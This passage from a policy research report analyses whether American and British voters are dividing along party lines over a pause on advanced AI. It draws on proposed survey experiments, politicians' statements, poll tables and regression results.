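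In a simple version of the cue experiment, every respondent would read a proposal to halt the training of more powerful models until developers had met stated safety conditions. One group would read only the proposal. Another would also read that leading Democrats support the pause and leading Republicans oppose it, and a third would read the reverse. Everyone would then say whether they supported the pause, opposed it or didn't know.

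The main measure is how much the gap between Democrats and Republicans changes when names appear. Measuring this change means comparing four groups, so if support is near 50% and each group has n people, the standard error is 1/√n. To be detected four times in five, a 10-point change must be 2.8 times the standard error, so n = (2.8/0.10)² = 784. Three versions and two parties make six groups, or about 4,700 people before weighting. A British version could use the same number by recruiting only Labour and Reform UK supporters.

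Half of the respondents should also read a fuller account of the pause, with the best arguments on each side. If the cue changed the views of people who saw only the short description but had little effect on those who read the arguments, Bullock's result would apply to AI too, and a well-informed debate could limit leaders' influence. Measuring the effect as precisely in each half as in an undivided sample would require twice as many respondents.

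Using real statements, such as those of Trump and Bernie Sanders in September 2026, would make the cues more believable and avoid deceiving respondents. But respondents who already know about the statements will have reacted to them before the experiment starts, even in the group that sees no names, so the measured effect would be too small. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people beforehand where they think each party stands, and by interviewing the same people before and after a leader's next major statement.

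If naming the parties in a survey question widened the gap between Republicans and Democrats in whichever direction the names suggested, especially among people who follow politics closely, current opinion would do little to prevent a partisan split. If the names barely changed either party's answers, the future partisan gap would depend much more on voters' own views about AI than on Trump's opposition to a slowdown.

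## What American and British politicians have said and done

Party leaders can divide voters over an AI pause only if they take opposite sides and their voters notice. By the end of September 2026, Donald Trump had rejected a slowdown and Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to pause advanced AI, but each man's own side was divided. In Britain, the politicians who want to ban superintelligence come from several parties, and the Labour government opposes their bill.

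### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision from Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. A state that regulated AI during that time would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Eichen and colleagues report that 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the provision, as did many other state and federal officials from both parties. They call the provision a moratorium, but it would have paused state regulation of AI rather than AI development.

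The vote against the provision showed only that nearly every senator would let states decide whether to regulate AI. It did not commit senators to supporting regulation, let alone a pause, because someone who wanted no new AI laws could still object to Congress taking the decision away from the states. Eichen and colleagues go further than the vote supports when they treat it as a sign that politicians in both parties agree on regulating AI.

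The agreement did not last. In September 2025 Michael Baumgartner, a Republican in the House of Representatives, introduced a bill to temporarily block state AI laws. When Republicans tried again that December, the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, avoided taking a position and said the matter had not yet reached the leadership. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that 56% of Democrats in a poll of 2,257 likely voters, published that week, wanted Jeffries and his Senate counterpart to stop the Republicans. The poll's sponsor, Demand Progress, was campaigning for this, so the figure may be high. Still, many Democratic voters had already formed an opinion on state AI laws without a cue from Jeffries.

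### The Sanders bill

On 23 September 2026 Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democrat in the House, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems.

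The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" (forced dissolution) for companies. Casar said the bill would also immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including AI that replaces humans in developing new AI.

The scope of the permanent ban is unclear. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a summary of the bill that sets a lower threshold, covering AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A voter who wants to ban AI far beyond human ability might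 not want to ban AI that meets only the lower threshold.

MeriTalk's date of 3 September for the bill is probably wrong, because in the press release Casar says that Trump wants to "encourage" superintelligence, apparently referring to Trump's speech at the United Nations later that month. The date matters because The Blaze suggested that Sanders's proposal had widened the gap between left and right in POLITICO's poll. The bill itself cannot have affected the answers, because Public First finished interviewing eight days before it appeared, but Sanders may have discussed the idea earlier.

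Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and the Los Angeles Times treats the bill as a guide to how the Democratic Party's progressive wing is approaching AI. The day before the bill appeared, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, announced a plan to regulate AI. That month, stricter rules had support in almost every part of the party, but support for a pause came mainly from its left.

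### Trump and the Republicans who want limits

Trump's position on the pace of AI development is much clearer. In September he posted that the only guardrails AI needs are a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). At the UN General Assembly he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control" and said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Hughes, in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, writes that Trump had previously dismissed concerns about AI safety as a "hoax".

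Trump was less clear about regulation. In the same speech he said that the Department of Justice would watch superintelligence closely and that the United States would develop it "safely and responsibly". On 29 September he signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit reported that the accord covered internal controls and outside auditors but was voluntary and had no legal force. It does not slow development, but it allows a Republican who wants some oversight of AI companies to believe that Trump wants it too.

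Several prominent people on the right have asked for more. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, has called for federal action on AI, according to The Straits Times. In October 2025 he also signed the Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. It would make developers of the most advanced systems submit them to a government testing programme, and a developer that failed to comply could not deploy its system. Hawley's bill is still regulation, so Bannon is the better example of a Trump ally who wants development itself to stop.

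Elon Musk, who spent heavily on Trump's 2024 campaign, endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. Republicans who followed the news closely would have heard Trump reject a slowdown while one of his best-known donors supported one.

In the Reuters poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

### Whether Republican voters followed Trump

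A poll on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump dismissed the need for guardrails, asked 1,007 likely voters about his AI policy and their own priorities. *Trump and AI* (2026), the one-page document of results, states that respondents came from online panels and that the margin of error is 4 points. It does not name the pollster or the sponsor, so readers cannot check who chose the questions or why. The figures therefore deserve less weight than those from an identified pollster.

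| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump as president | 37% | 4% | 77% | 32% |
| Approve of his handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove of his handling of AI policy | 52% | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 29% | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Put safety first on AI | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Put innovation first on AI | 12% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
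| Think Trump puts innovation first | 55% | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 13% | 3% | 28% | 9% |

Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy, while 77% approved of him as president. Most of that difference comes from Republicans who had no opinion on the policy. Among those who had one, 69% approved, so he faced little open opposition on AI from his own party.

Although 73% of Republicans put safety first, they had not necessarily rejected Trump's position. Only 42% thought he put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% were not sure. Most Republicans had either not heard Trump's view on AI or had understood it differently from most other voters. In Zaller's terms, they had not yet received the message, so their answers cannot show whether they would have accepted it.

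Some Republicans knowingly disagreed with him. Since 73% put safety first and 42% thought he put innovation first, at least 15% did both. At least 13% put safety first and also approved of his AI policy. These views are consistent for anyone who believed he shared their priority.

Poll respondents can also choose "safety" much more easily than a pause. In POLITICO's poll of the same week, Trump voters were about evenly divided between a pause and continued development. A clear majority should have favored continued development if Trump's supporters had quickly adopted his position, but he had spoken only a day or two before most of the interviews, and many respondents would not have heard him.

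Approval of Trump's AI policy was higher in the AP-NORC poll later that month, at 31% of all adults, but hardly anyone in that poll was undecided. The difference from the 19% in *Trump and AI* is therefore probably due to how the two pollsters handled people without a firm view, rather than a rise in support for Trump after his UN speech.

Pollsters also disagree about which party benefits from the issue. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a "significant advantage" for the Democrats in a survey of 1,074 likely voters in mid-September, but AP-NORC found the parties almost level on trust. In the Rasmussen survey, 64% wanted the government to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, a change small enough to be due to chance.

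### The industry's money

AI companies and investors gave money to both parties, mostly to influence regulation. Their two main political networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal records, cited in HR NEWS (2026).

Leading the Future, the larger network, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants a single national framework for AI, which reporters at the news site NOTUS interpret as a way to stop states enforcing their own laws. A rival network, Public First, wants companies to disclose more about their models and wants states to keep their powers. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit in that network, on condition that the money not go towards elections.

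Each network has one fund for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, so neither encouraged voters to link AI regulation with a single party. Neither network's stated aims include a pause in AI development, so their spending could make state laws or company disclosure a campaign issue without prompting debate about a pause.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him and Public First spent about $13.2 million for him. Together that was about 42% of what the networks spent on primaries nationwide. Bores lost by 39.1% to 35% with most of the vote counted. The winner, Micah Lasher, was supported by the state's governor, the retiring congressman, and a fund backed by Michael Bloomberg that spent $10 million.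 The result is weak evidence of what Democratic voters think about AI and can't show whether they differ from Republicans.

After that race the networks largely withdrew. By late October they had spent about $8.5 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and only 5% of their direct spending over the whole campaign had gone to contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes the retreat to public hostility towards AI and data centres. If that is right, this hostility largely kept the industry out of the contests where Democrats and Republicans might have had to take opposing sides.

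### Salience and the midterm elections

Voters gave politicians little reason to take sides. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last on a list of 13 issues that people said they cared about, as Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development*. A new organisation founded by Bores commissioned the poll and had good reason to want AI to rank high, which makes the low ranking more believable. Half of these voters said that AI was moving too fast, so the low ranking did not mean that they approved of its speed.

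When voters don't see an issue as important, they have less reason to learn where the parties stand on it. Politicians can also change position with little political risk. A senator who ignores a policy that most voters support but few consider important will probably lose few votes over it.

The Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result mainly to inflation, corruption and exhaustion with Trump. In the exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that the economy was voters' most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. Neither account gives AI a role, so the result is not a mandate for a pause. It removes the Republican majorities that faced the Sanders bill in September, but Trump can still veto anything Congress passes.

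AI came closest to appearing on the ballot in local votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has argued for building more data centres, acknowledges in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that restrictions won in the vast majority of cases. It adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to planning rules.

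Ohio voted for Trump in 2024, so some of his supporters presumably backed these restrictions. This is weak evidence of support for an AI pause, because people object to data centres over electricity bills, noise and land use, and a town that refuses one does not stop a company from training its next model elsewhere. Sanders has nevertheless cited the results in calling for a national ban on data centres. If other Democrats take up that call, a local issue that has crossed party lines could become a partisan national one.

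### Burnham's government

Britain's Labour government has promised AI regulation and rejected a ban on superintelligence. In its 2024 manifesto, the party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not introduced a bill more than a year later. Ministers spoke mostly about growth. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Starmer, then prime minister, called AI a chance to "turbocharge growth" and improve public services.

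Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the Financial Times judged that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him at first. By September he had given his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. He told the UN that Britain would be an "honest broker" for global safety standards, and his officials threatened AI companies with legislation if they were not open about new models. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, publicly criticised Burnham for not joining an initiative on global rules led by Norway and Finland and backed by more than 20 countries.

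At the start of October, Narayan said there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and argued for a middle ground between that and "boomerism", as PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported. Burnham sounded much more alarmed on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, that the world was at a "tipping point" and that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement.

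His proposals were still a form of regulation. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027:

- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

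The release sets no limit on the pace of development. Burnham's main principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, could justify a pause if nobody knew how to control a new system, but the release does not propose one. It also promises good jobs and growth from AI. A Labour supporter would learn from it that AI is dangerous and that the government wants international rules, but not whether party loyalty means supporting a pause.

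### Cross-party campaigns in Parliament

The push for a ban has come from individual MPs and peers, usually with help from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. In January 2026 Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked the government in the House of Lords about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister began the reply with AI's potential for science, public services and growth (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Three weeks earlier a Conservative peer, Lord Fairfax, had opened a Lords debate on the risks of superintelligence, including human extinction.

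On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of seriously damaging the security of the United Kingdom. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to progress far, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government backing.

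Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) names Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians among the signatories. They include John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

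More parliamentarians have endorsed regulation than a ban. Sobel counted over 125 who supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, while about 70 signed the letter calling for a ban. Those are roughly 9% and 5% of the 1,400 or so MPs and peers. One campaign group recruited these supporters and sought them in several parties, so their party labels are not evidence of how common these views are in each party.

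In May, Sobel also proposed an emergency "kill switch", an amendment that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened a catastrophe. It had the support of 11 MPs. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* names two Labour and two Conservative supporters, including the former science minister George Freeman. In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled a similar amendment. Nation.Cymru's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* reports that the government rejected the idea, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

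The same objection applies to a pause in Britain alone, since American and Chinese companies lead AI development. It is a weaker objection to an international agreement, which Sobel's supporters also want.

Other cross-party work has been limited to regulation. In a September report, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, asked for an AI bill, a single regulator and a ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights (LBC, *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*). In November Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, secured what Davies (2026) calls the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber (*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Lake wanted binding rules and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", which is closer to the Sobel bill than to a general pause.

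These campaigns make it hard to tell where most British parties stand. Conservative politicians have supported both the ban and the kill switch, but none of them committed the party's leadership to either. Clement-Jones has long spoken for the Liberal Democrats on technology in the Lords, so his amendment is closer to a party position, but it concerns emergency powers rather than a pause.

Neither Reform UK nor the Greens are in Stan's list of signatories' parties. Both had more support than Labour or the Conservatives in Diffusion's survey, so a clear statement from either could reach more sympathetic voters than one from Burnham. Nigel Farage is friendly with Trump and might follow him in opposing limits, but Bannon, another right-wing populist, supports them. The Greens' supporters were the least keen on a British AI industry, so the party's leaders would find it easy to adopt a cautious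 position.

### Agreement on growth

Labour and the Conservatives have both presented AI as a source of growth and treated safety as a matter for experts. In 2023 the last Conservative government published a policy paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* and set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which Labour kept. In July 2026 a minister told the Lords that a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill would help the country seize AI's opportunities, according to *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026). Hansen, writing from the Labour left in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, argues that the party abandoned its manifesto promise for this weaker bill.

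Because the parties agreed, their supporters had no partisan cue on a pause. They did hear a shared message about AI in general, which was that it would bring growth. If that message had worked as Zaller's model predicts, Labour and Conservative supporters who follow politics closely would be more optimistic about AI than those who don't. Yet half of Britons wanted a pause in September. Either the talk of growth persuaded few people, or people saw no conflict between wanting AI's benefits and wanting to stop development at its current level.

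A message shared by both main parties may also have had the opposite effect on people who distrust those parties, such as the Green and Reform supporters who opposed sharing NHS data. If so, the British gap in support for a pause would be between supporters of the two traditional governing parties and supporters of their challengers.

Pollsters could use Burnham's warning in November to test whether Labour supporters follow their leader. If they do, their concern about AI should have risen faster than other voters' since then. If people worry less about a technology when their own party is in charge of it, Labour supporters should have stayed calmer than other voters. Pollsters would need to repeat a question they asked before 30 November and publish the answers by party.

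## Reasons for caution shared by left and right

Supporters of rival parties may hold similar views on AI because they fear the same things about it. They may also agree for different reasons. For example, a socialist may want to stop companies getting richer, while a religious conservative may object to machines that imitate people. Agreement for different reasons would be easier to break up, since a government could address one side's worry and ignore the other's.

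In recent American polls, Democrats are more worried than Republicans about almost every danger of AI that pollsters have asked about, although most Republicans share several of these worries. This doesn't fit well with the parties having the same reasons for caution, since similar proportions of each would then name each danger. It also doesn't fit well with each party having its own reasons, since Republicans would then worry more about some dangers and Democrats more about others.

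### Five risks and three benefits

Ipsos interviewed 2,545 American adults for ABC News and The Washington Post on 9–13 October 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the percentages of respondents who saw a high risk of various harms as AI grows. The figures on benefits come from The Pulse of NH, a New Hampshire outlet that carried the same story.

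| Answer | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| High risk of many jobs disappearing | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| High risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
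| High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Big chance of making everyday tasks easier | 34% | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| Big chance of US dominance in AI | 30% | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| Big chance of creating many new jobs | 13% | 9% | Not reported | 17% |

For hacking and jobs, ABC News reports only that there were majorities across partisan groups, so the gap between the parties could still be wide. For example, if the three groups were the same size, an overall figure of 73% could come from 86% of Democrats, 73% of independents and 60% of Republicans.

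Inequality is the risk that most clearly divides the parties. Similar majorities at every income level expected AI to increase it, so the 30-point gap between the parties probably has little to do with what people earn. It looks more like their old disagreement about inequality extended to AI. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI than other threats* found the parties much closer on the economy as a whole, with 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to do it more harm than good.

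The partisan gap on extinction seems to depend on how strong a fear the poll measures. It was 7 points in the University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, which asked whether AI would threaten humanity's future, and 10 points in POLITICO's, which counted people who saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity. It was 16 points in the October poll, which counted only people who saw a high risk. Many Republicans take the danger seriously but don't consider it high.

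Belief in a high risk of extinction can't explain all the support for a pause in either party. In September, support among Harris voters was 18 points higher than the share of Democrats who saw a high risk of extinction a month later. Among Trump voters, it was 20 points higher than the share of Republicans who saw a high risk. The comparison is rough because the two polls grouped people differently, but a good part of the support in both parties must come from people who have other worries or think a moderate risk of extinction is enough to justify a pause.

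The October poll also found that 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg survey had found almost the same in February, so the incidents of the summer seem to have changed few minds on this question. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement (about 6 in 10 of the party), 80% approved of his handling of AI, as did 49% of other Republicans, which makes about 68% of Republicans overall. At least 22% of Republicans must therefore have approved of his handling of AI while thinking the government was doing too little to regulate it.

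### Jobs

In June 2026, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Konduparty (2026) reports that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans had this worry, and suggests that political or educational differences may explain the gap. Education is the less likely explanation, because the worry was fairly even across education levels, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). In Britain, too, the left-wing group in the British Social Attitudes survey was more worried than the right-wing group about robots replacing care workers.

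In a May poll by CBS News (2026), most Americans, both younger and older, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left have both attacked AI as a threat to working people, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

Job losses are therefore a shared reason for caution, but not a strong reason for a pause. Most pause proposals would leave existing models in use, so employers could keep replacing workers with them. A voter whose main fear is unemployment might benefit more from retraining or a tax on automation, but the parties disagree about taxes.

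### Human control, children and faith

AP-NORC found that most Democrats and most Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control. That could mean preventing an AI system from escaping its developers, or preventing people from depending on AI for every decision. The October question about decision-making covers only dependence, which 55% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats saw as a high risk. Dependence is one of the more widely shared fears, but a pause would do little for people who already depend on today's chatbots.

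Voters can hold several of these worries at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main concern was losing jobs like his own to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the killer robots in the film *Terminator*.

Harm to children may be an even more widely shared worry, though the evidence for this is thinner. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Americans as "in sync" in their concern about AI's effect on the youngest generation. A month later, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had Echelon Insights poll likely voters about the proposal to stop states regulating AI. According to a summary by the campaign group Public Citizen, nearly three in five voters opposed the proposal, including half of Republicans. But 81% agreed that Congress should not stop states from protecting children's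 safety and privacy online.

Mentioning children probably accounts for some of that difference of more than 20 points, although the second question was about the internet in general. Neither question was about the pace of AI development. An age limit could satisfy parents who want chatbots kept away from their children, without any company slowing down.

Religious and moral objections exist, since faith leaders were among those who called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, but they are harder to assess. Rasmussen Reports recorded religious affiliation in a survey that spring, in which 72% of likely voters were concerned about AI. But even a large difference in concern between, say, evangelicals and atheists would not show that evangelicals objected on religious grounds, because the two groups also differ in age, region and party.

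The lack of polling on moral objections may make Republicans look less worried about AI than they are. Pollsters have often asked about jobs and inequality, which are familiar Democratic subjects. They might find Republicans more worried than Democrats about some other issues, such as AI replacing family and church, or political censorship by AI, which Republicans feared from social media algorithms in 2021.

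### Distrust of technology companies

The December 2025 poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress asked likely voters whether they trusted AI companies to "adequately prioritize safety". It found that 78% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 58% of Republicans distrusted them, while 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted them (Demand Progress, *National AI Toplines*, 2025). The other 24% of Republicans had no opinion, which accounts for part of the 20-point gap in distrust between the parties. Among people with an opinion, 91% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans distrusted the companies.

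The parties were closer on the role of large technology companies in AI policy. Common Dreams reported that 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that these companies have too much influence over it.

The poll's sponsor campaigns for AI regulation and around that time led a coalition of more than 250 groups against a federal ban on state AI laws (Demand Progress, 2025). Its choice of questions may have inflated the overall level of distrust, but this is less of a concern when comparing answers to two of its questions. When voters chose between two worries about regulating business in general, 65% of Democrats picked one and 61% of Republicans picked the other. When the subject was AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans picked the same worry, almost certainly that the government would do too little. Many Republicans who dislike regulation of business seem to make an exception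 for AI.

The exception may not last if Republicans come to like the companies. In Axios's annual poll of company reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. People can think well of a company and still not trust it with safety, but a widening gap is the opposite of what lasting distrust in both parties would produce.

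Distrust extends to politicians as well as companies. The October poll asked which party people trusted more on 13 issues. On AI, 49% trusted neither, the highest share for any issue, followed by 41% on corruption in government (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026). Scientists have called for a pause more prominently than either party has, but voters do not see them as neutral either. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), AI "is not a polarized issue", but the parties differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

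### The University of Massachusetts Amherst regression

A well-known claim that party makes no difference to opinion on AI comes from a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll of 1,000 people, which YouGov conducted on 4–9 April 2025 (UMass Amherst, *Views on DEI, Trans Rights, Higher Education, and AI*, 2025). Eichen and colleagues expected Democrats and Republicans to disagree about strict government regulation of AI, since the parties usually disagree about regulating business. They found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were in favour, but that party had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology and other traits.

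The control for ideology could have absorbed most of that gap. Leaving the other controls aside, the regression divides it into two parts:

gap between the parties = effect of party itself + (effect of one step in ideology × steps between the average supporters of each party)

Suppose ideology runs in five steps from very liberal to very conservative. The average Republican is two steps to the right of the average Democrat, and each step to the right lowers support for strict regulation by 6 points. Republicans are then 12 points less likely than Democrats to want strict regulation. Ideology accounts for the whole gap and party itself has no effect, but the gap is still entirely political.

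The poll was also too small to rule out an effect of party. With 350 people from each party, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 8.6 points after weighting. Separating party from ideology makes the estimate less precise because the sample has few conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans. If the correlation between party and ideology were 0.7, the margin would grow by 40%, to about 12 points. A party effect as large as the entire gap would then be statistically insignificant about half the time. Eichen and colleagues give no coefficients in their article, so readers cannot see how much of the gap remained after accounting for ideology.

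If party had little effect after accounting for ideology, that would suggest Republicans were judging AI more by their own values than by what their party told them, though politics could still have mattered.

Other polls also show that most supporters of both parties want some regulation. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation. This 4-point gap is smaller than the 12-point gap in the Massachusetts poll, perhaps because "more" regulation is a weaker demand than "strict" regulation. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities of both parties backed five regulatory proposals even after hearing that regulation could harm innovation.

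### What predicts support for slowing or banning AI

The polls above measure worries and support for policies separately, but a survey by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to AI, connects the two. It covered 1,099 American adults in May–July 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results.

Respondents rated each statement on a scale from 1 to 7. Three statements about public campaigns and government regulation measured support for slowing AI. Support for a ban was the average rating of three others, about banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. Perceived risk was the average rating of four statements about extinction and about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations.

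The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when each trait rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The regressions also controlled for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity and exposure to AI. An asterisk marks coefficients that are not significantly different from zero.

| Trait | Slowing, risk left out | Ban, risk left out | Slowing, risk included | Ban, risk included |
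|---|---|---|---|---|
| More conservative | 0.01* | 0.10 | −0.03* | 0.04* |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05* |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of support. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk, about 1.6 points on the scale, was associated with about 0.8 points more support for slowing AI and almost 1 point more for a ban. Demographics, ideology and exposure to AI explained only 6–8% of the variation in support, but adding trust and perceived risk raised this to 46%.

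Ideology had little effect on support for slowing AI, even before the researchers controlled for trust and perceived risk (coefficient 0.02, margin of error about 0.06). This is better evidence of agreement than the Massachusetts result, because it rules out all but a small effect and the model had no party variable that could absorb part of ideology's effect. Conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did. More than half of that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for perceived risk, which implies that conservatives saw a little more risk than liberals in 2023. That fits Pew's finding that Republicans were then the more concerned party. Some conservatives may also have objected to sentient machines on moral grounds, but the analysis does not separate the item on sentient machines from the other two.

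Bullock and colleagues write that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but two of the three questions they used to measure that trust asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. On the single question about trust itself, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust companies and the technology. The relationship was positive (a coefficient of 0.09) only in a comparison of people with the same levels of trust in companies and the technology. A voter who distrusts everyone involved may want AI slowed but doubt that the government could do it.

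The perceived-risk coefficient gives a rough idea of how much of today's partisan gap comes from different levels of fear. If opinion follows a bell curve, the October figures of 40% and 24% put Democrats about 0.45 standard deviations above Republicans in fear of extinction. Multiplying that by the coefficient of 0.49 predicts a gap of 0.22 standard deviations in support for slowing AI. The September gap on a pause, 58% against 44%, is about 0.35 standard deviations. Different levels of fear could account for roughly 9 of those 14 percentage points.

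This estimate assumes that the 2023 relationship still holds, that it applies equally in both parties, and that fear causes support for a pause. People may instead call AI dangerous because they already want it stopped. The index also leaves out jobs, children and inequality, so it cannot show which fear matters most to either party's voters. Pollsters could find out by asking those who support a pause for their main reason, in their own words, and publishing the answers by party.

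## Questions about AI that divide the parties

Fear of AI seems to explain only part of the gap between Harris and Trump voters on a pause. Other disagreements may explain the rest, and campaigners can make those matter more by raising them. The most common argument against a pause is that China would gain from it. Data centres and distrust of the government also divide Democrats from Republicans, though neither is simply related to support for a pause.

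### Competition with China

In June 2024, the race with China did not seem to divide the parties. In an AI Policy Institute poll that month, 75% of each party preferred taking a careful approach over being the first to have extremely powerful AI. The wording of the careful option probably helped. According to TIME, it meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so Republicans who worried about China had a reason to choose it. The parties differed more on a measure aimed directly at rivals. The institute found that 73% of Republicans wanted to outlaw exports of powerful models to potential adversaries, compared with 59% of Democrats.

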